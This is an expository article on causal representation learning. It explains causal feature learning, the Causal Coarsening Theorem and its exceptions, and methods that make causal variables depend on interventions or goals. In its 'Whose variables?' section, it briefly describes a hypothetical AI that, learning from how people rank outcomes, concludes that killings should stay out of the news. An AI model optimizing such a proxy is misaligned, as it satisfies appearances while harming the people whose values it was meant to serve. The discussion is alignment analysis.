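# Discovering High-Level Causal Variables from Low-Level Data

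## The problem of finding the right variables

Discovering high-level causal variables means starting from fine measurements, such as pixels or particle positions, and working out which coarser quantities belong in an account of what causes what. The problem spans machine learning, statistics and the philosophy of science. The usual first example is the gas in a room. An ordinary room holds roughly $10^{27}$ molecules, and a complete mechanical description of the air lists a position and a velocity for each, but someone deciding whether to turn on the heating needs only the temperature.

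Each entry in the long list is a micro-variable, a fine-grained quantity that one could in principle measure. One full setting of all the entries is a microstate. Temperature is a macro-variable: its value is a function of the microstate, and a vast number of microstates share each value. Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, takes temperature to be the mean kinetic energy of the particles. For a simple gas of $N$ particles with masses $m_i$ and speeds $v_i$, and with $k$ for Boltzmann's constant, that amounts to

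$$T = \frac{1}{3kN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i v_i^2 .$$

If two gas molecules of equal mass swap velocities, the microstate changes but the temperature $T$ does not. Any rule that maps microstates to the values of macro-variables is a coarse-graining. Some coarse-grainings are built into instruments. For example, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) points out that a thermometer measures the temperature of a gas but not the motions of its particles.

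The molecules of a gas constitute its temperature, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause it. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, make this distinction for images, where pixels constitute a feature such as a horizontal bar. Their test for causation is whether one thing can change independently of the other, at least to some extent. Nobody can change the temperature of a gas without changing the motion of at least some of its molecules, so the relation is not causal.

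Temperature is a function of the microstate, but so are infinitely many other quantities, such as the number of molecules now heading for the window at more than 500 meters per second. Temperature stands out because microstates with the same temperature behave alike for many purposes. CFL's *What is Causal Feature Learning?*, the introduction to a software package that builds macro-variables, gives the example of whether the air conditioner turns on. It adds that the details worth keeping depend on the task.

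### A basic causal vocabulary

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and some noise. For example, in a model of a room with a heater that responds to the weather outside, heater output depends on outdoor temperature, and room temperature depends on both heater output and outdoor temperature. In a survey of causal machine learning, Kaddour and Lynch (2022) explain that such a model lets one reason about the effects of changes to the data-generating process and about what would have happened had things gone differently.

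An intervention sets a variable from outside the system, for example by jamming the heater at full power. In the model, this replaces the equation for heater output with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a suitably external causal process that need not involve human action, so a short circuit that jams the heater would count as one.

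A confounder is a common cause that makes two variables correlate when neither affects the other. For example, cold weather raises both heating bills and glove sales. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain the data but that nobody has measured. Outdoor temperature would be a latent variable for an analyst who has only the heating bills and glove sales.

Variables are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to a specified set of harmless changes. For example, an analyst might recover every rise and fall of the outdoor temperature but be unable to tell whether the scale should be Celsius or Fahrenheit. Answers that differ only by these harmless changes form an equivalence class. The simplest definition in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) requires each learned variable $Z_j$ to equal $\psi_j(Z^*_{\pi(j)})$,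 where $Z^*$ stands for the true variables, $\pi$ shuffles their order and each $\psi_j$ is an invertible function of one variable. Each learned variable then corresponds to exactly one true variable, though the order and scale may differ. A weaker version guarantees only that blocks, or groups of variables, are recovered. For example, the horizontal and vertical position of a ball might be recovered as two numbers that together determine where the ball is, though neither number alone gives its height.

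The most important distinction is between prediction and causation, and the standard illustration is the barometer. In a 1969 example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* retells, a fall in atmospheric pressure makes the mercury in a barometer drop and, shortly afterwards, causes a storm. Suppose pressure falls on 30 days in 100, storms follow on 80 percent of those days and on 10 percent of the others, and the barometer is always accurate. Then the probability of a storm given a low reading, $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low})$, is 0.8. If someone instead forces the reading down by hand on randomly chosen days, the pressure is unaffected, and the probability of a storm is $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low})) = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$, the same as the overall probability of a storm. Pressure is the confounder,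 and once its value is known, the barometer adds nothing to the forecast.

A variable learned from raw data can predict an outcome without causing it. For an algorithm learning to predict storms from photographs of a weather station, the position of the barometer needle is an excellent feature, but moving the needle would not change the weather. Chalupka and colleagues add that the reading may well be a cause of whether somebody packs an umbrella. Whether a feature counts as causal therefore depends on the effect in question, and their proofs concern causal partitions, which group microstates by what they do to a chosen effect under intervention.

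### One step before causal discovery

Statisticians and computer scientists have worked for decades on causal discovery, the inference of causal relations from data. Eberhardt describes the usual procedure in *Causal Macro Variables*. The analyst starts with a table whose columns are variables $x$, $y$ and $z$ and whose rows are samples, then adds assumptions, for instance that there are no feedback loops and no unmeasured common causes. The result is an equivalence class of causal graphs. If $x$ and $z$ correlate but become independent once $y$ is known, then $x \to y \to z$, $x \leftarrow y \leftarrow z$ and $x \leftarrow y \to z$ all fit, and the table alone is not enough to choose among them.

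All of this assumes that someone has already chosen the columns of the table. Suppose the data are photographs of faces and viewers' ratings of how attractive the faces are. Symmetry appears to influence the ratings, but a camera records only pixels, so somebody had to think of symmetry, define it as a function of the pixels and add it to the table. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) observe that most work on causality "starts from the premise that the causal variables are given". They call the missing step causal representation learning, the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) writes the setting as $X = g(S)$, where an unknown function $g$, called the mixing function, produces the observed data $X$ from a small number of causal variables $S$. The learner has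 only $X$ and must recover the variables in $S$ and the causal relations among them.

Skipping this step can do harm. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a risk factor for heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of the cholesterol carried by low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and by high-density lipoprotein (HDL). Chalupka uses a simple model in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. In this model, "lower your total cholesterol" is an ambiguous instruction, because two patients can reach the same total by changing different parts and end up with opposite results. Drawing the arrows between "total cholesterol" and "heart disease" more carefully won't fix this, because the fault is in the variable. Eberhardt notes that if the two parts had the same effect, their sum would have been a perfectly good cause. Whether a coarse-graining is too coarse is therefore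 an empirical question that experiments can help answer.

How often do researchers choose badly? I know of no count, and

*The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), a review of real datasets, offers only the judgment that the usual preprocessing, which turns raw high-dimensional measurements into tidy columns, probably leads to choosing the wrong variables.

A similar problem arises in neuroscience. In a common kind of experiment, researchers prepare pictures based on their guesses about what a neuron responds to, such as whole faces, partly hidden faces, or an eye or a mouth alone, and then sort the neurons by their responses. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, ask what happens if none of the guesses matches the feature that drives the neurons. They propose showing a broad range of images and computing from the recordings which features of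 the images make a difference and which features of the neural activity change.

### Whose variables?

Even if a procedure finds a macro-variable that really does cause things, a person may care about a different one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent whose goal is to keep a region of gas at a given temperature, which it understands in terms of moving atoms. When the agent adopts a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal is no longer defined. To resolve such an "ontological crisis", de Blanc proposed mapping the states of the new model back to those of the old, with the map chosen so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible.

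In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a related difficulty that arises between a person and a machine. He models the person as an agent with a causal model of the world and a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), which the agent tries to maximize in expectation. The inputs to the utility function are variables in the person's own model, and most of them are latent. For example, people care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from light and sound. They also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. They want other people to be happy, not just to look happy.

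If an AI learns from how a person ranks pictures of possible worlds, the person will give low rankings to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and the AI may conclude that killings should stay out of the news. Watching what the person does is not enough either, since people can value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect. Some latent variables also match nothing in the world, as when a person wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts the person's model may then predict badly, while one that uses a better model may have no variables for the quantities on which the person's utility depends.

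Wentworth does not think every case is hopeless. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and looking at one tree tells you something about the next, so a mind with a very different model could still notice it. A review published with the essay raises an objection I find persuasive

People learn, so no one is tied to a single fixed model. The reviewer would define utility on a loose outline of the world and require every detailed hypothesis to come with a map into that outline. A preference about the gas's temperature would then survive a change in physical theory, as long as the new theory includes a coarse-graining that yields temperature. The reviewer concedes that the scheme leaves open what to do when two hypotheses fit all observations equally well.

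Two models can agree on every prediction yet use entirely different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove under what condition one model's latent variables must be functions of the other's, and they call variables that meet this condition natural latents. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. The June 2026 essay *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes this line of work for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs and trees and very rarely considering friendship, loyalty or goodness, which are closer to what people argue about when they argue about values.

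### Three separate claims

The claim that an algorithm has "found the right variables" may mean that the procedure has only one answer, that the answer is causally correct, or that the answer is the variable people care about. One of these can be true without the others.

Identifiability means that a problem has a single answer, but that answer need not be causally correct. For example, there is only one correct way to sort the weather-station photographs by how probable a storm is after each, yet that sorting depends heavily on the barometer needle, which doesn't cause storms. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) makes the same distinction in its definitions. Identifiability requires unique recovery up to a stated equivalence class, and causal representation learning also requires that the recovered factors respond predictably to interventions. Even when the factors are truly causal, the remaining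 ambiguity could matter. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identify which changes of representation preserve every higher-level causal model built on blocks of latent variables. Their guarantee holds only if someone updates the record of which block stands for which concept whenever the representation changes.

A variable can be causally correct without being one that anyone cares about. Suppose a viewer looks at photographs of people and rates how well their lives are going, and we search for the feature of the photographs that causes the ratings. A sound procedure should return something like "looks happy". That answer could be unique, and it would pass a causal test, since retouching a frown into a smile would raise the rating. But the viewer wanted to know who was actually happy.

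Learning the variables first and matching them to human labels afterwards often fails. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains why, using a network that learns to read handwritten digits only from their sums. Relabeling can fix a network that has shuffled the digits, for example by consistently reporting an 8 as a 4, but it cannot separate two digits that the network has merged into one concept. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a further problem, in which a translation between two sets of concepts is formally valid but pairs each concept with its opposite. Selecting the intended translation then requires something beyond the formal structure, such as human labels.

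We start with proofs because they show exactly what we must assume for a procedure to have a single answer. We then cover experiments with known answers, discoveries in natural data, studies of trained neural networks, and finally experiments on people.

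## Proofs about grouping low-level states by their causal effects

Causal feature learning builds macro-variables by grouping microstates that have the same effect. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt developed it between 2014 and 2017, mainly for vision. The microstates are images $I$, and the effect is a behavior $T$ that either happens ($T=1$) or does not ($T=0$), such as a neuron firing within half a second of the image appearing. A hidden confounder $H$ may influence both. Chalupka and colleagues assume that the behavior comes after the image and that the image does not depict it, so the behavior cannot cause anything in the image.

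### Two ways to group images

The observational partition puts two images in the same class if the behavior is equally likely after each of them when an observer merely sees them turn up. (Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction, defines its "causal states" in much the same way.) The causal partition applies the same test after an experimenter puts each image on the screen. The two probabilities are

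$$P(T=1\mid I=i)=\sum_h P(T=1\mid i,h)\,P(h\mid i)$$

$$P(T=1\mid do(I=i))=\sum_h P(T=1\mid i,h)\,P(h)$$

and they differ only in the last factor. An image that turns up by itself is evidence about $H$, whereas an image that an experimenter chose is not. Given the images, the behavior and the true probabilities, there is exactly one partition of each kind. The hard part is finding the causal partition without experimenting on every image.

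The visual cause $C$ is the macro-variable whose value is the causal class of the image. Chalupka and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of bars. A hidden fair coin $H_1$ adds a vertical bar to the picture when it lands heads, and a second fair coin $H_2$ does the same for a horizontal bar. The behavior depends on whether the picture has a horizontal bar and, separately, on how $H_1$ landed. For example, $H_1$ might stand for whether there is a tree nearby. With rounder numbers than in the original, the example looks like this:

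| Image | $H_1$ when the image arises naturally | $P(T=1)$ when seen | $P(T=1)$ when set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bars | tails | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | heads | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | tails | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Both bars | heads | 0.9 | 0.75 |

There are four observational classes but only two causal ones. If an experimenter shows a picture without a horizontal bar, the coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so the probability of the behavior is $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.4=0.25$. With a horizontal bar it is $0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.9=0.75$. Drawing a vertical bar doesn't change either probability, because it doesn't change the result of the coin toss.

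The spurious correlate $S$ is a second macro-variable that distinguishes the observational classes inside each causal class. In this example, $S$ is the presence of a vertical bar. An intervention on $C$ changes the image so that $C$ takes a new value and $S$ keeps its old one, for example by adding a horizontal bar and leaving any vertical bar alone. An intervention on $S$ changes its value while holding $C$ fixed. Changing only one variable can be difficult when both depend on the same pixels, as when $C$ is average brightness and $S$ is the presence of some shape. Sometimes no image has the required combination of values. Chalupka and colleagues consider this an ordinary limit on experiments and expect physical constraints to be even tighter outside the space of images.

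"Vertical bar" is a natural name for $S$, but the definition lets the analyst number the observational classes within each causal class in any order. $S$ could equally take the value 1 when a picture has no bars or both bars, and 2 when it has exactly one. Both versions give the same predictions, though only the first is a feature a person would be likely to name.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

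In the bars example, every causal class is a union of whole observational classes, so the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, this is almost always true. The corrected version, in Chalupka's thesis, covers discrete variables. It fixes the causal partition and the confounding partition, which groups images that have equal probability $P(i\mid h)$ under every state $h$ of the hidden variable. Among the joint distributions of $T$, $H$ and $I$ that fit both partitions, those where the coarsening fails form a set of measure zero.

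The proof starts from two images $i$ and $j$ in different causal classes and asks what it would take for them to share an observational class. By Bayes' rule, they would have to satisfy

$$\frac{\sum_h P(T=1\mid i,h)P(i\mid h)P(h)}{\sum_h P(i\mid h)P(h)}=\frac{\sum_h P(T=1\mid j,h)P(j\mid h)P(h)}{\sum_h P(j\mid h)P(h)}.$$

Multiplying out the denominators gives a polynomial equation in the parameters of the model. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area, so it is enough to find one distribution for which the equation fails. If images in $i$'s causal class always produce the behavior and images in $j$'s class never do, whatever the state of $H$, then the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have no volume.

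"Almost all" means all but a set with no volume, so parameters drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, and changing both the 0.4 and the 0.6 in the bars example to 0.5 produces one. Pictures with only a vertical bar and pictures with only a horizontal bar then belong to the same observational class, but their causal values are $(0.1+0.5)/2=0.3$ and $(0.5+0.9)/2=0.7$, so no merging of observational classes can produce the causal partition.

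Biasing the coin would not break this tie, because the vertical bar shows exactly how the coin landed. Chalupka's proof varies only $P(h)$ at the final step, so it does not cover cases like this one. The sketch above covers them by also varying $P(T=1\mid i,h)$.

The theorem's first version, in the 2014 paper, held the observational partition fixed instead, and it was wrong. Chalupka credits Jiji Zhang with finding the error. In the altered bars example, if the tie stays at 0.5 and the probability of the behavior is $a$ with no bars and $b$ with both, the causal values are $(a+0.5)/2$ and $(0.5+b)/2$, which differ unless $a=b$. So when the tie is held fixed, nearly every choice of $a$ and $b$ is an exception to the theorem.

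This matters in practice because an analyst starts from the observational partition. Two images may tie, predicting the behavior equally well, either because they have the same effect and the same relation to the hidden variable or because different effects and different confounding happen to balance. Chalupka assumes that the second kind of tie never happens, arguing that the first kind is to be expected if nature contains macro-variables. But exact ties of either kind have zero volume in the full space of distributions. The theorem therefore cannot show that macro-variables exist, and it helps only someone who already has reason to think they do.

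Chalupka and colleagues note a close connection between their theorem and faithfulness, the common assumption in causal discovery that causal influences do not cancel out exactly. A good thermostat violates this assumption by design. The heater works harder in cold weather and the room stays at the same temperature, so heater output and room temperature are uncorrelated even though the heater warms the room. I would be wary of relying on the theorem in any system that regulates itself, which includes most of biology.

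### Fewer experiments

A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take more than $10^{30}$ forms, far too many to test one at a time. If the coarsening rule holds, testing one image from each observational class is enough, which means four experiments for the bars. The procedure first estimates the observational classes from passive data and picks a representative of each. An experimenter shows each representative repeatedly and records how often the behavior follows. Every other image in the class receives the same causal value as its representative, and a neural network trained on these labels predicts the causal values of new images.

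Some experiments remain necessary because observational data alone do not determine the causal partition. Suppose that the vertical bar were the cause and $H_2$ the confounder. The observed probabilities could still be 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so observation could not distinguish this system from the original. But the causal classes would now be pictures without a vertical bar, at 0.35, and pictures with one, at 0.65. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020), which adapts the method to an agent's goals, therefore overstates the result when it credits Chalupka and colleagues with proving that observational data are almost always enough to learn the causal partition.

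When the rule holds, the Complete Macro-variable Description theorem shows that $C$ and $S$ together are the most compact summary of what an image reveals about the behavior. First, $P(T\mid I)=P(T\mid C,S)$, so replacing the image with the two macro-variables loses no predictive information. Second, any other variable $X$ that predicts equally well has at least as much entropy, a measure of information. Each pair of values $(C,S)$ has its own observed probability, so any $X$ that yields the right probability also determines the pair, and a function of $X$ cannot have more entropy than $X$. In the bars example, the four kinds of picture are equally common, so $C$ and $S$ each have one bit of entropy.

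Even when the cause $C$ is separated from the correlate $S$, $C$ can still carry some non-causal information about the behavior $T$. Suppose that there are only two possible images, all black and all white, and that a hidden variable influences both which one appears and how the viewer behaves. If the two images have different effects, each is its own causal class and its own observational class. $S$ is then constant, but $P(T\mid C)$ generally differs from $P(T\mid do(C))$. The observed correlation between $C$ and $T$ can therefore give the wrong size for the effect, even though every distinction that $C$ makes is causal.

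### Tests with a manipulator function

If $C$ really is the cause, changing it should change the behavior. Chalupka and colleagues therefore define a manipulator function, which takes an image $i$ and a desired causal class $k$ and returns the closest image in that class:

$$M_C(i,k)=\arg\min_{j\,:\,C(j)=k} d(i,j).$$

The distance $d$ compares images pixel by pixel. In practice, a neural network is used in place of $C$, and the algorithm searches for an image close to the original that the network assigns to the desired class. The experimenter tests this image on the real system, adds the outcome to the training data and repeats the process. The procedure doesn't check that $S$ stays the same, and keeping the image close to the original is only a heuristic for that.

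The first test, GRATING, used computer-generated pictures with at most one horizontal and one vertical bar, and random noise in about 3 percent of the pixels. The manipulator failed to change the cause in almost 40 percent of attempts in the first round, but in only about 6 percent by the twentieth. It had learned to add and remove horizontal bars, ignore vertical ones and leave more of the irrelevant pixels unchanged. This is good evidence that the search works when a clean cause exists, though the researchers built that cause into the data.

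A bar in these pictures is a complete row or column of black pixels. According to Chalupka, a perfect manipulator would therefore remove a horizontal bar by deleting one pixel from it. Most people would still see a bar, so the cause found here differs slightly from what they would call a bar.

The second test used people as the behaving system. The behavior was whether a person would say that an image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, showed a particular digit, such as a 7. Ten neural networks, one for each digit, altered 1,000 images each, either turning other digits into the network's digit or making that digit unrecognizable. In each round, 200 online workers typed what they saw or entered a question mark. Five people judged each image, and the majority decided its label. The networks then trained on the answers.

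The error fell from round to round, while the average size of the changes grew. Turning a 9 into a 0 that people accept means redrawing whole strokes, whereas the early networks made smaller changes that altered their own classifications but not people's. Chalupka and colleagues compare the process to training a classifier to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool it. The variables here match human categories because human judgment was the chosen effect. But the experiment barely tests the coarsening theorem, because the digit labels already came from showing pictures to people, so there was no confounding to remove.

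### Grouping effects as well as causes

The results so far require someone to define the behavior in advance. In 2015 the same researchers removed that requirement by letting the effect be a set of microstates too, such as recordings from many neurons. Their method groups two causes together if setting either one gives the same distribution over all the fine-grained effects, and two effects together if they are equally probable under every setting of the cause. The coarsening theorem holds for both causes and effects, with the same kind of exception. Chalupka and colleagues later used this version to look for El Niño in data on winds and sea temperatures.

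The definition for effects can separate two effects even when they are equally strong evidence about the cause. Suppose that one effect has probability 0.2 under one cause and 0.4 under another, while a second effect has probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. Seeing either effect favors the second cause by a factor of two, yet the definition puts them in different classes. The classes therefore depend partly on how finely the instrument divides up the effects.

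Chalupka tested the method on a simulated population of 100 neurons. A horizontal bar in the picture made 50 of them fire together in a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar made the same 50 fall into a 30-hertz rhythm with probability 0.8. The other 50 followed a separate rhythm half the time, whatever the picture. The algorithm received 10,000 pictures, 2,500 of each of four kinds, and recordings with the neurons in shuffled order. It recovered the four kinds of picture and the four kinds of response, and ignored the irrelevant rhythm. Grouping the recordings by similarity would have split each true class in two.

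The result is one cause with four values, whereas a person would describe two causes, a horizontal bar and a vertical bar. Chalupka relates the two descriptions using subsidiary variables, which are coarser versions of the cause and the effect that still have a well-defined causal relation. "Horizontal bar" and "pulse" qualify, since adding a horizontal bar gives a pulse with probability 0.8 whether or not there is a vertical one. The pair fails if "vertical bar" replaces "horizontal bar", because a picture with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0 or 0.8, depending on the rest of the picture.

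Almost all systems have no subsidiary causes. When a system does have them and they do not interact, Chalupka takes them as a strong sign of separate physical mechanisms. This part of the theory seems to me to come closest to the variables people use, but finding subsidiary causes takes a lot of computation because the algorithm tries every way of grouping the values of the effect. The number of groupings rises from 15 for an effect with four values to 115,975 for one with ten.

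### Near-ties and finite data

An analyst can never confirm from real data that two probabilities are exactly equal, so they have to choose a tolerance. But closeness, unlike equality, does not define distinct groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, images with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.54 match, and so do images with 0.54 and 0.58, but the first and last do not. Any grouping then depends on the clustering rule as well as the data, so it is no longer guaranteed to be unique.

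Chalupka's simulation of skin conductance illustrates the scale of the problem. In this invented system, red surroundings raise conductance, and a hidden variable, latitude, affects both conductance and the colors people see. The hues truly form four observational classes and two causal classes. One representative hue from each observational class was tested in 25 trials. An above-average response followed the two red hues 22 and 23 times and the other two hues once and 6 times. The true probability for both non-red hues is 0.1, but the estimates were 0.04 and 0.24. Merging them correctly requires a tolerance above 0.2, which could erase a real difference in another system.

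The number of classes is usually unknown as well. Chalupka suggests starting with slightly too many classes and then merging those that behave alike. But when the algorithm was set to find six classes of hue instead of four, one class included hues from both sides of a true boundary, an error that merging cannot fix.

Near-exceptions to the coarsening theorem are more worrying. If the two middle probabilities in the bars example are 0.49 and 0.51 instead of 0.5 each, the theorem holds, but it takes about 5,000 pictures of each kind before the gap reaches two standard errors. With less data, the analyst will probably put both kinds in one class, test a single picture and apply the result to the whole class, even though the true causal values are 0.295 and 0.705. So even a very small difference in predictions doesn't guarantee similar effects. Testing several members of each class would offer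 some protection but reduce the saving.

Continuous quantities such as temperature have uncountably many values, and in 2017 Chalupka knew of no coarsening theorem for that case. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem by dividing continuous variables into bins. However, binning introduces error into causal estimates. Ou and Nabi (2026), in *Coarsening Bias from Variable Discretization in Causal Functionals*, show that under smoothness conditions this error is approximately proportional to the bin width. Collecting more data with the same bins does not remove it, because binning changes the quantity that the analyst is estimating.

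Even temperature fails the strict definition. Chalupka points out that an air conditioner responds to the molecules near its sensor, and one could in principle speed those up and slow others down without changing the room's temperature. Two microstates with the same temperature would then have different effects. Such arrangements are extremely improbable, and no experiment could check every microstate for them, so Chalupka accepts macro-variables that are "fuzzy around the edges". The theorem covers only exact classes, and nobody has yet proved a version for fuzzy ones.

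## How the chosen effect, interventions and goals change the variables found

Every causal partition is relative to some effect, so the choice of effect strongly influences which variables are found. For example, a picture with a vertical bar and a picture without one can belong to the same causal class if the effect is a neural pulse, but they belong to different classes if the effect is a 30-hertz rhythm.

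### More effects, finer classes

Adding an effect can split causal classes but never merge them. If two images produce the same joint distribution over effects $E_1$ and $E_2$, they also produce the same distribution over $E_1$ alone, so each class for the pair lies inside a single class for $E_1$. Chalupka and colleagues combine macro-variables by taking a product of partitions, $C_1\otimes C_2$, the coarsest partition that refines both. In their simulated neuron example, "horizontal bar or not" and "vertical bar or not" combine to give the four kinds of image. The partition for two effects can be finer than this product, since two images may produce the same distribution over each effect separately but differ in how often the effects occur together.

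Considering enough effects at once can make the causal variables as fine-grained as the microstates. Suppose that each pixel of a 10-by-10 black-and-white image controls its own lamp, which lights when the pixel is black. There are two causal classes of image relative to any one lamp, but $2^{100}$ relative to all 100 lamps, which is one for every possible image. Chalupka and colleagues accept that macro-variables may turn out "barely coarser (if at all)" than the micro-variables, and they regard whether useful ones exist as an empirical question.

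Human goals are often coarse. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of hunger, where a coarse model is good enough for planning a meal because it hardly matters what someone eats or where. But people have many goals at once. A partition built around hunger alone would merge two meals that are equally filling, even if only one is safe for someone with a nut allergy.

### Interventions nobody can perform

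Causal classes also depend on what experimenters can do. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of actions they can take on the rest of the system while setting the microstate, including leaving everything else alone. They can tell microstates $i$ and $j$ apart only if, for some action $a$ in $\mathcal{A}$,

$$P(E\mid do(i),a)\neq P(E\mid do(j),a).$$

For example, two variants of a gene might differ only in how the carrier responds to a certain drug. Until the drug exists, no experiment can distinguish the variants, so the causal partition puts them in the same class. Once the drug exists, that class splits in two, even though the genes have not changed.

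Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, developed a method in which this dependence is easy to see. The researcher picks a number $Y$ that a simulation produces and wants to know what drives it. The algorithm learns a coarse cause $Z$, a weighted sum of the fine variables, along with a rule $\omega$ that translates interventions on the fine variables into interventions on $Z$. These are shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable without cutting it off from its own causes. The algorithm minimizes

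$$\mathbb{E}_{i\sim P(i)}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\hat P^{(i)}(Y,Z)\,\|\,P^{(\omega(i))}(Y,Z)\right)\right],$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the simulated distribution of $Y$ and $Z$ is from the coarse model's prediction. The average runs over whatever interventions $i$ the researcher chose to include.

One example is the chain $X_1\to X_2\to X_3\to Y$, in which each variable equals the previous one plus noise. If the researcher can shift all three $X$ variables, $Z=X_3$ is the only perfect answer, up to rescaling, because every influence on $Y$ passes through $X_3$. If the researcher can shift only $X_1$, then $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all work perfectly, so the answer is not unique. The uniqueness theorem therefore requires interventions on every variable that $Z$ may draw on. It also assumes a linear system with Gaussian noise and no feedback from the target to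 its candidate causes.

In one experiment, a simulated ball rolled between two wells and $Y$ indicated where it came to rest. The learned weights were largest around the time when the ball either crossed the hump or fell back. The ball's position just before the end predicts $Y$ better, but a push at that stage rarely changes the outcome. In another experiment, springs connected four masses and $Y$ was the speed of their center of mass along a diagonal. The algorithm found two causes, the horizontal and vertical motion of the whole system, and weighted each object's velocity in proportion to its mass, which gives momentum, the quantity a physicist would choose. However, the researchers had already defined $Y$ using the center of mass, so they had supplied much of the coarse-graining themselves.

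A follow-up, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), still requires a predefined target. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) call the original method "target-centered" and instead try to learn a general coarse model.

Even the direction of causation between two macro-variables can depend on the available actions. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) describes a system in which $X_1$ causes $Y_1$ while $Y_2$ causes $X_2$. Let $\bar X$ be the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\bar Y$ the average of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Someone who can act only on $X_1$ and $Y_1$ will conclude that $\bar X$ causes $\bar Y$, while someone who can act only on $X_2$ and $Y_2$ will conclude that $\bar Y$ causes $\bar X$.

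Their solution is to define causation from a list of elementary actions. $X$ causes $Y$ if the list contains two kinds of action and no others: actions that change $P(X)$ but not $P(Y\mid X)$, and actions that change $P(Y\mid X)$ but not $P(X)$. They apply a version of this rule to a hutch of rabbits. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises total consumption but not consumption per rabbit, while an appetizer raises both. Consumption per rabbit therefore causes total consumption. When food is scarce, adding rabbits lowers consumption per rabbit but does not change the total, while extra food raises both, so total consumption causes consumption per rabbit.

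Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition depends on which actions are elementary, and they mostly leave that choice open. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) adds that the definition requires an available action for every variable. A graph of a confounder, a treatment and an outcome would therefore not count as valid if experimenters could change only the treatment. This is a serious objection, since in many clinical trials they can change nothing else.

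In *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016), the philosopher James Woodward judges variables by how well they serve the aims of causal inquiry. Intervening on a good variable has unambiguous effects, and it should be possible to set the variable independently of the others in the model. The hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else cannot be set independently because they must add up to 24. Janzing and Garrido Mejia use this example to show that the health effect of more work is undefined until someone specifies which activity gets less time. Such criteria can rule out bad variables, but many different sets may meet them.

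### Two brands of cigarettes

David Kinney and David Watson argue in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that the original method is flawed because it ignores what the investigator cares about. They imagine an agent deciding whether to smoke. Each cell below gives the probability of dying at that age if someone sets the agent's smoking habit, followed by the agent's utility in parentheses.

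| Choice | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marlboro | 0.026 (−950) | 0.25 (1,100) | 0.698 (2,100) | 0.026 (2,150) | 1,772.0 |
| Other brand | 0.024 (−990) | 0.25 (1,050) | 0.702 (2,050) | 0.024 (2,145) | 1,729.3 |
| Nothing | 0.001 (−1,000) | 0.05 (1,000) | 0.948 (2,000) | 0.001 (2,050) | 1,947.05 |

The original method treats the two brands as different because 0.026 and 0.024 are not exactly equal. It also merges death before 50 with death after 90, because the two are equally probable under each choice. The example is unrealistic in making smokers more likely than non-smokers to reach 90, but the same problem would arise wherever two very different outcomes had matching probabilities.

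Kinney and Watson's alternative, pragmatic causal feature learning, takes a utility function $u(c,e)$ over causes and effects as an additional input. The expected utility of setting the cause to $c$ is

$$EU(c)=\sum_e u(c,e)\,P(e\mid do(c)).$$

Two values of the cause are pragmatically equivalent if both reach the maximum expected utility or if neither does. Two values of the effect are equivalent if they have the same utility under every value of the cause. Not smoking has the highest expected utility, so the two brands are equivalent. No two ages at death have the same utility, so the effect keeps all four of its values.

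The method puts the two brands in the same class because both have a lower expected utility than not smoking, regardless of how similar they are. A lethal poison would join the same class if it also had a lower expected utility than not smoking. If the agent is unable to quit and only the two brands remain, Marlboro becomes the best option, so the method separates the two brands it was supposed to merge.

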